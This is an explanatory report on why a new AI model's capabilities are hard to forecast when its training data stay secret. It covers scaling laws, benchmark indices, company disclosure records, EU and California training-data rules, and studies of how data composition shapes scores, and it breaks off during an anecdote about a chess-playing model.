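# Why it is hard to predict a new AI system's capabilities when its training data are not public

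## What does it take to predict the next AI model?

A capability forecast is a prediction of what an AI model will be able to do, made before the public can try it. This report covers large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which learn from very large collections of text and can then write, code and operate other software. Many people who forecast these models' abilities work outside the companies and have only public information. These outside forecasters can study a company's past models, prices and announcements, but they rarely know what it trains its models on, because the leading companies disclose little about their data.

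A well-posed forecast names a test and a date, gives probabilities for the possible results, and states a rule for deciding which result occurred. A forecast such as "AI will soon be good at mathematics" is of little use because it can hardly turn out wrong. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a question on a prediction market where people bet play money, has all the parts of a well-posed forecast. FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has 43 problems that the research institute Epoch AI calls exceptionally difficult in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Traders bet on the highest accuracy that any AI system will have reached by 31 December 2026. In one snapshot from that year, they gave a 30% chance to a score from 60% up to 70%, 27% to a score from 70% up to 80%, 16% to anything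 higher, and the remaining 27% to scores below 60%.

The settlement rule is much longer than the question. It excludes systems that submit many answers and let an automatic grader pick the right one, since a human mathematician normally has to commit to a single answer. It also caps computing costs at what the same work would cost in human wages. If there is evidence that a model was trained on the problems, its score can be adjusted or thrown out, and Eli Lifland has the final say. If Epoch AI publishes a revised Tier 4 of comparable difficulty, the revised version counts. This clause proved useful, because a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Forecasts do sometimes become impossible to score. For example, Metaculus, another forecasting platform, annulled the FrontierMath part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, a question with a September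 2026 deadline.

### How a company makes a model

A company starts work on a model by gathering text from the web, code repositories, books and scientific papers, licensing some material from publishers, and generating more with the models it already has. It then removes duplicates, spam and pages that automatic classifiers rate as poor, and decides how heavily to weight each part of what remains. The kinds of material in the final mix, and the share of each, are called the data composition. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) sorts training text into web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing. Published descriptions of models usually don't give a much finer breakdown. The paper illustrates the importance of composition with an extreme case, in which a trillion words of training text would be useless because every word is "the".

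Pretraining comes next and is the broadest stage. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. After trillions of such predictions, the model has learned grammar, many facts, programming languages and some ability to reason. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so the company has to make most of its data decisions early, although it may still change the mix of data towards the end.

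A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or finish jobs. Post-training, which covers all the later stages, is meant to fix that. The company usually trains the model on examples of good answers and on judgments about which of two answers is better. It also uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reinforcement learning environment is a set of such tasks with automatic scoring, such as a faulty program with tests that a correct repair would pass. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the solution, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm,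 as in choosing a new research direction. The environments a company builds or buys therefore strongly influence which skills improve in its next model.

Testing begins during training, and some of it involves outsiders. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff and ten business days of access to the model. For the successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) dated its observations 23 September and published them on 9 November. For almost seven weeks, a small group of people knew roughly what the model could do while outside forecasters were still guessing. Finally, the company decides whether to release the model. If it does, it usually publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests and risks. It may also keep the model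 for in-house use, in which case the public may learn nothing about it for some time.

### Training compute, loss and the scaling law

The quantity that pretraining reduces is the loss, or prediction error. For a text of $T$ tokens, it is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

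A model that gave the correct token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of about 0.69. If the probability were one in ten, the loss would be 2.3. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because nobody can predict text perfectly.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per parameter per token. By this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, leading systems first passed 10²⁴ FLOP around 2023.

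A scaling law connects these quantities. Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted the best-known early version in 2020, which Liu and colleagues write as

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The other four symbols are constants, which researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to their losses. A bigger model or more data lowers the loss, but by less each time, and a shortage of one limits how much adding more of the other lowers it. With unlimited data, the second term disappears and the loss becomes $(N_c/N)^{\alpha_N}$, so each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-\alpha_N}$. If $\alpha_N$ were 0.08, each doubling would reduce the loss by about 5%. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published a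 similar law with different coefficients in 2022.

Researchers typically fit such a law with everything else held fixed, including the model's architecture and training data. The formula accounts for the number of tokens but not their content. If a company replaces half of its web text with code, the old constants may no longer hold, and someone has to train a new series of small models to find out. The company can do this, but an outside forecaster who has never seen the data cannot, and has to use constants fitted to someone else's data.

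Even a correct prediction of a model's loss would be incomplete, because people who use the model care about the tasks it can perform. Task performance often improves as loss falls, but Liu and colleagues point out that performance on some tasks is hard to predict from loss alone. On a few tasks, performance gets worse with scale before it gets better.

### What the scores measure

For this reason most capability forecasts aim at test scores directly. A single benchmark is easy to understand but has a short useful life: once the leading models all score near 100%, it can no longer separate them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one answer to this. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, using a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams.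 It gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and chooses the values that best fit all the known scores under the formula

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI gives the example of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, which have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. To go from an expected score of 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope, and about 35 more on WeirdML.

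The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, a measure described below. The index is calculated only from benchmark scores, without training compute, release dates or information about data. One therefore cannot tell from an ECI value whether a model improved across the board or whether its developer trained it heavily on the kinds of task that the benchmarks contain. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and that the index will then overrate some models. It also refits the whole index as new results come in, which can shift the values of old models slightly, so anyone who forecasts an ECI value should say which version of the index will be used to judge the forecast.

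A time horizon expresses capability as a length of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals first attempt most of the tasks, and METR averages the times of their successful attempts. An AI agent, which is a model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%. The result describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent can run, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

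A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ widely.

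Long horizons are also hard to measure, because the original suite contained few long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A forecaster who had predicted 20 hours could learn little from such a wide interval about how accurate the prediction was. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

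### Three sources of error

With measures like these, a forecaster can extend the trend of past scores, or can reason from how much data exists for a task, how much compute it needs, and how easily a computer can score attempts at it. Erdil argues that extending the trend works better for tasks that models already do passably, and that reasoning from the task's demands works better for tasks they cannot yet do. Hidden information weakens both approaches. A trend may break when a company changes its data, and an outsider who reasons from a task's demands still has to guess whether the company is trying to meet them. But some forecasting error would remain even if companies disclosed everything.

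Disclosure would remove the part of the difficulty that comes from facts only the company knows. These include the data composition, the list of reinforcement learning environments, and the scores of any internal model (one the company has trained and may be using but has not released). Such facts can stay hidden from the public even when the company shows them to an outsider. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

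Some of what an outsider would like to know about a future model has not been decided yet. In January, the company's managers may not have decided whether to give the autumn model an extra month of reinforcement learning on legal work, or whether to release their largest model or only a smaller, cheaper one. Even an insider could only estimate the odds of each choice, though more accurately than an outsider could.

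Finally, some outcomes are unpredictable even with all the facts. A team may know every document in its training set and still not know whether training a model on checkable coding problems will also make it better at work that needs judgment. People who have seen the evidence may also not know what it means. Much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible readings, and METR reports that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it.

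How much each of these contributes depends on how far ahead the forecast is made. A week before a release, the company has made nearly all its choices and run most of its tests, so an outsider's error comes largely from lacking information that somebody already has. Two years before, much of the training data may not exist, and the company knows little about the model that it could keep secret.

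## What do AI companies disclose about their training data?

In 2020, an outside forecaster could look up what OpenAI's best model was trained on. The company's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, listed five data sources, with the size of each and its share of the training mix. Filtered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, made up 60% of the mix. Pages that Reddit users had linked to made up 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and Wikipedia 3%. Readers could calculate from these figures that the model went through Wikipedia about three times but saw less than half of the filtered web text.

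OpenAI had stopped publishing such figures by 2023. In its technical report on GPT-4, it described the training data only as public data, such as text from the internet, and data licensed from other companies. It did not disclose how it built the dataset, the model's size, or the training compute, citing competition and safety.

AI companies now commonly describe their training data only in general terms. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card with extensive test results for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model (Anthropic, 2026). The card described the training data as "a proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (material generated by AI models), but gave no quantities. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of the release by the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the training data and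 methods as "undisclosed".

Some developers publish their training data in full. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, releases its OLMo models with their training data and the code used to train them. The data for the first version came from Dolma, a collection of about three trillion tokens of text. Anyone can download it and measure how much of it is computer code. Fully open models like OLMo differ from open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, whose developers release the parameters but keep the training data private. OLMo is less capable than the leading commercial models, and the composition of its data is only a rough guide to theirs.

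### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic record of what AI companies disclose. The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data, and gave one point for each sufficient disclosure. Of these indicators, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, including data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use after release. Two team members scored each indicator independently, agreed 89% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

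The final average was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the average of 37 in 2023, the Index's first year. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. Elon Musk's company xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14.

The fall in the average score from 58 to 40 overstates how much companies changed their behaviour. Only 9 of the 100 indicators were the same as in 2024, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49. But disclosure did decline. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Of the 23 companies the team contacted, 7 agreed to submit a report, compared with 14 of 19 the year before.

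Training data was one of the areas in which companies disclosed the least. The table shows the percentages that Wan and colleagues report for IBM and seven better-known model developers, converted to points.

| Company and model | How the company acquired its data (out of 12) | Properties of the data (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 12 | 5 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 4 | 1 |
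| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 1 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 13 companies | 3.7 | 0.8 |

The last column matters most to a forecaster. Its five points are for the amount of data, the mix of languages, the mix of subject areas, third-party access, and a description detailed enough for someone else to rebuild the dataset. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned their single point for disclosing the amount of data, so IBM was the only company in the table to disclose its mix of subject areas.

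None of the 13 companies disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If the test questions were in a model's training data, its score overstates its ability, and outsiders who extrapolate from that score will carry the error into their forecasts. Companies were more open about post-training. Seven of the 13 listed the capabilities they had optimised for, which at least shows where they have been putting their effort.

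These scores describe the companies' flagship models of May 2025, all of which newer models have since replaced. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, lists the December 2025 edition as the latest, and there is no sign of a 2026 edition. The journal version of the paper, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026), reports the same study, so articles that place the fall to 40 in 2026 are repeating the 2025 result.

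### Why companies keep their data secret

Competition is the most obvious reason companies withhold details about their training data. Suppose a company finds, after dozens of expensive trial runs, that a certain share of synthetic mathematics problems makes its models reason better. A rival that reads the figure can use it without paying for the trials. In its lawsuit against a California disclosure law, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect, as Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions from METR's assessment.

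California's lawyers replied that the law requires only high-level descriptions, and that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. Wan and colleagues add that companies facing similar pressures disclose very different amounts, which suggests that much of the secrecy is a choice. IBM earned every available point for its data, and disclosure has not driven it out of business, but it has less to lose because it sells mainly to other companies and does not compete to build the most capable model. California's reply also depends on the descriptions being vague. The exact share of each kind of data would help a forecaster far more than a list of broad categories, but it would also help a rival more.

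Copyright gives companies a second motive for secrecy, since a published list of sources can become evidence against them. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one suit over books. In a case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge found it "rather fanciful" that there were no others, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Authors and publishers can't enforce their rights if they don't know who used their work, but forecasters need much less detail. If a company said that books made up 15% of its training mix, it would confirm that it had used books without identifying any of them.

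The third argument is about security. Someone who knew which websites a company collects from could plant text there to corrupt a future model, and a detailed recipe might help others build a dangerous model. These are stronger reasons to withhold lists of websites and details of methods than to withhold the overall proportions of code, books and web text. Wan and colleagues point out that Anthropic and Google cite security when they withhold other information, but both disclose how they protect their models against theft. The researchers think companies can provide that level of detail with little or no loss of security.

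Secrecy about training data causes problems besides making capabilities hard to predict. Several research organisations and AI researchers told the court in the xAI case that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

### The EU's public summary of training content

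The European Union's AI Act requires any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. This requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The summary follows an official template. The company states whether it used public datasets, private datasets, pages collected by web crawlers, data from its users, synthetic data, or anything else, and describes each in a few lines. It also ticks one of three size bands for each medium. For text, the bands are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

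These bands are too wide to distinguish one leading model from another. The middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range, and the top band has no upper limit. Two models with the same number of parameters could train on 15 trillion and 150 trillion tokens and both fall in the top band, although the second would need ten times the training compute by the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. In its first summary, xAI put Grok 4.5 in the top band for text, images, audio and video, as Maynard notes in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*.

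Open Future, a European policy organisation, had proposed that the template require exact figures for the size and composition of each dataset. The EU's AI Office chose broad ranges instead, as Open Future explains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the summary as a way to make training data more transparent and to help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights.

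Companies were slow to comply. Four months after the duty took effect, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's newest models. The leading developers still had none in March 2026, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Many more summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule.

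The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, searches for these summaries and grades them. It had found 39 by 7 August, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80. The tracker also lists 46 models that appear to need a summary but for which the group could not find one, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

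AIAL grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, from A+ to F. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 received C and D+, and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro received C+ and C. The highest grades went to small or publicly supported projects, such as the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, which received A and A+.

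The low grades reflect missing details. In its August review, AIAL found that no company had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for the domains. Most companies said they used Common Crawl but not which version, so outsiders could not check which pages it contained. Google sometimes covered a family of models with one document, even though it had trained them in significantly different ways.

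The AI Office has begun to press companies for more disclosure, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including some that had not published a summary. The Commission can eventually fine a company up to 3% of its annual turnover. This pressure may produce more summaries, but even a perfectly completed template would not give the share of each kind of data.

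### California's AB 2013

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, a developer must post documentation about its training data before it makes a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The law lists 12 topics for the documentation, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (which can be a range), the types of data, the dates of collection, and whether the developer used synthetic data. AB 2013 sets no penalty, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

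California's rule could be more useful than the EU's because it requires documentation before release, but OpenAI met it with a single web page of a few paragraphs that covers all its systems. *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the total as "trillions of tokens", does not break this down by category, and refers readers to the system cards for more information. The page names no individual models, so OpenAI can release a new one without updating it.

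OpenAI's and Anthropic's filings both kept to broad descriptions and left out details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Other companies are likely to do the same. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that many developers seemed to have waited to see what these two companies would file, and expected those developers to model their own documents on the two filings.

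The courts may strike down even this modest requirement. xAI has sued to block it, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak and the Fifth by taking its trade secrets (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continues. The judge objected to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

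xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, Popular AI reports, and the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so a ruling would not settle whether the law is constitutional. It could still matter well beyond training data. Legal experts quoted in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* fear that a broad ruling for xAI would undermine other transparency laws, including ones that legislatures have yet to pass.

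### Would these filings help a forecaster?

OpenAI has filed EU summaries of the training data for GPT-5.5 and for GPT-6 Astra, which it released a little over four months later. If the summaries were informative, a reader should be able to compare them and see how OpenAI changed its data between the two models. The table sets out the main entries from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

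| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion |
| Audio and video | More than 1 million hours of each | More than 1 million hours of each |
| Latest date of data collection | February 2026 | 6 August 2026 |
| Period of web crawling | About 2018 to December 2025 | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
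| Released OpenAI models named as sources of synthetic data | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 |
| Release in the EU | 23 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Date of the summary | 29 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |

OpenAI's two documents give identical size bands and describe the data in almost the same words. Neither gives the share of code, books, web pages or synthetic text, so OpenAI could have doubled the proportion of code between the two models without having to change either description.

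The dates are slightly more informative. OpenAI collected some of GPT-6 Astra's data as late as 6 August, four weeks before the release, so it can evidently add material close to the end of development. But it does not say how much it added or at which stage of training. OpenAI also says the crawling period began in 2013, two years before the company was founded. The material may come from older archives, but OpenAI does not explain the date in the summary.

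The template formally covers post-training. For both models, OpenAI says that it worked with experienced professionals to create data representing "real-world knowledge work". It also used specialised models to generate examples for purposes such as reasoning, coding and safety. This confirms that OpenAI is trying to improve its models at office work, which people familiar with its products would already have expected. OpenAI does not list its reinforcement learning environments or indicate how much training went into each skill, so a forecaster would not know whether to expect a larger gain in, say, legal work or spreadsheet work.

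The timing of the summaries further limits their value. The one for GPT-6 Astra is dated one day before the model's EU release, but the one for GPT-5.5 came 97 days after that model's. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, more than seven months after the model came out. Anthropic did better with Claude Opus 5. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) is dated 23 July 2026, which AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives as the model's publication date, but by then people could test the model directly.

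A summary published too late to help predict one model's capabilities could still help with the next model. If each summary gave the exact share of each type of data, a forecaster could see whether a company had been moving from web text towards code or synthetic data, and could assume that the shift would continue. Current summaries are not precise enough for this. OpenAI also states that its figures for GPT-6 Astra apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so later versions of the model may be released without a new summary.

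## How much does training data change what a model can do?

Liu and colleagues tested how much knowing a model's training data helps a forecaster. They predicted the test scores of 92 open models, released between 2019 and 2024, with and without a description of each model's data. Outsiders can't do this for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. The descriptions improved the predictions modestly on average, since a model's size and number of training tokens already explained much of the difference in scores. For a single skill, such as programming or chess, data can matter much more than this average suggests.

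### Predicting scores with and without the data

The 92 models ranged from 11 million to 110 billion parameters. For each one, Liu and colleagues recorded the number of parameters and training tokens, details of the architecture, and the share of training text in each of five categories, such as code and books. Many developers had published only part of this information, so the team also used text the models generated.

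The team then built two predictors for each of 12 benchmarks. The basic one used only the number of parameters and training tokens, while the fuller one could also use the facts about data and architecture. Both consisted of decision trees, which sort models into groups by simple questions (such as whether a model has more than 7 billion parameters) and predict a score for each group. The researchers fitted the predictors to two thirds of the models and tested them on the remaining third, repeating this until each third had been used for testing. The table gives the average error in percentage points on six of the benchmarks, along with the error of a predictor that always guesses the median score.

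| Benchmark | Task | Median guess | Size and tokens only | With data and architecture | Reduction in error from the extra facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| Lambada | Supplying the last word of a passage | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
| ARC Challenge | School science questions | 13.23 | 4.36 | 3.67 | 16% |
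| MMLU (with five worked examples) | Exam questions in many subjects | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 | 11% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.29 | 17% |

Across all the benchmarks, the extra facts reduced the error by between 3% and 28%. Scale, meaning size and token count, reduced it more. On ARC Challenge, scale removed two thirds of the median guess's error, and the extra facts removed only another 5% of that error. On HumanEval, scale removed only 31% and the extra facts another 10%, so predictions were still off by almost 7 points on average.

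These figures may overstate the value of knowing the data. Some of the improvement came from knowing the architecture. For HumanEval, the fuller predictor used two details of the model's design as well as the shares of code and English text. The team also chose which facts to include by checking which ones reduced the error on these same 92 models, which probably makes the fuller predictor look slightly more accurate than it is.

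Other features of the study may make training data look less important than it is. Five broad categories can't distinguish a good textbook from a bad one, so the predictor never had a full description of the data. The models also differed ten-thousandfold in size, and almost any measure of ability will correlate with size over such a range. Size is less useful for predicting which of three leading companies will have the best coding model next spring, because their models are much closer in size. For closed models, outsiders usually don't have even the two numbers that the basic predictor used.

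The predictors could not forecast today's leading models in any case. A decision tree treats a model larger than any it was fitted to like the largest ones it was fitted to, so it can't extend a trend. Liu and colleagues put the usable range at up to about 100 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, whereas OpenAI reports training GPT-6 Astra on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Few of the 92 models had more than 50 billion parameters. All were base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, so the study leaves out the stage in which companies now develop many of their models' most valuable skills.

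### How much code to include

The share of code was among the most informative facts about a model's training data. Models with more than about 20–25% code tended to do better on HumanEval than expected from their scale alone, and worse on language tests such as Lambada. Liu and colleagues concluded that 15–25% code is a reasonable compromise, and that around 8% would be best for a developer interested only in reasoning in ordinary language.

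But a pattern among existing models may have another cause. For instance, companies that use a lot of code might also filter their web text more carefully. The team therefore trained its own 460-million-parameter models on different mixes of text from Dolma, the open collection behind the first OLMo model, and kept everything else the same. Each run covered 10 billion tokens and took about six hours on eight chips. Models this small solve few problems outright, so the team measured their loss on the correct answers.

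Raising the share of code in the training data from 10% to 20% lowered the loss on HumanEval's solutions from 1.533 to 1.350. The loss fell to 1.331 at 25% and no further at 30%. This means that the probability the model gave to a typical correct token rose from about 22% with 10% code to 26% with 30% code. Language performance worsened only slightly, with the loss on Lambada rising from 3.406 to 3.426, and performance on school maths hardly changed.

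Doubling the share of code made these models clearly better at programming and barely affected their other skills. An outsider who did not know about such a change would have no reason to raise their forecast for programming more than their forecasts for other skills.

The other test gave a weaker result. Among the 92 models, those that wrote more web-like text tended to do worse on TruthfulQA. In the new runs, accuracy fell from 28.86% with 30% web text to 28.03% with 90%. On a test of 817 questions, that is a difference of about seven answers, which could easily be chance. All of these runs also stopped about a tenth of the way through a normal training schedule, and the best mix for a small, partly trained model may not be the best for a large one.

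### From training loss to task performance

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, and the forecaster then has to work out what that loss implies for actual tasks. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, investigated what this second step depends on. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. For each checkpoint they compared the loss on general text with the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, and found that the two usually follow a curve of this form:

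$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

The two $E$ terms are the lowest losses that a model trained on a given dataset could reach on the general text and on the task. The researchers estimated $K$ and $\kappa$ from the checkpoints. As training goes on, both losses fall together and the model moves down its curve.

The team then trained new models, changing one ingredient at a time, to see whether they fell on the same curve. Changing the training data produced a clearly different curve, and even removing duplicate documents from a dataset shifted the curve slightly. Changing the architecture had little effect, even though the team compared Llama, which uses the transformer design behind most language models, with Mamba, which processes text in a very different way. The method of splitting text into tokens had a minor effect. Model size,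 the length of text the model takes in at once, and the settings of the training program had negligible effects.

Four of the models show how large the effect of data can be. Each had about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu consists of web pages selected for educational value, and C4 is a broader collection of cleaned web pages. HellaSwag tests whether a model can tell how an everyday scene continues, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. Lower numbers are better.

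| Architecture | Training data | Loss on general text | MMLU loss | HellaSwag loss | PIQA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.02 | 3.96 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.01 | 3.94 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 2.95 | 3.76 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 2.94 | 3.73 |

The Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu's educational pages and the one trained on C4 were equally good at predicting general text, but the FineWeb-Edu model did much better on MMLU's exam questions and slightly worse on HellaSwag and PIQA. Someone who had studied the FineWeb-Edu model and knew the C4 model's exact loss would still have badly overestimated the C4 model's performance on MMLU.

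The exact gap should be treated with some caution, because it was 2.0 instead of 3.1 in a similar pair of Llama models with 365 million parameters, whose MMLU losses were 3.52 and 5.56. A lower loss also does not necessarily mean more correct answers. One Mamba model's loss on ARC Challenge fell smoothly throughout training, but its accuracy never rose above chance. Like Liu and colleagues, the team studied only pretraining, on models far smaller than the leading ones.

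Companies also keep their architectures secret, but if the result holds at larger scales, outsiders' not knowing the architecture seems to matter little at this step of the forecast. Architecture can still affect how much compute a model needs to reach a given loss.

### The chess-playing model of 2023

In September 2023, people discovered that a new OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was surprisingly good at chess. It was a completion model, which continues text instead of replying in a conversation, so a user could give it the record of an unfinished game and it would supply the next move. Carlini, a computer scientist who describes himself as a very casual player, connected it to the chess site Lichess and found that it could beat him. He thought it played like a human, building a strong position and then launching an attack apparently meant to end in checkmate. One of his coworkers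 beat it that way.

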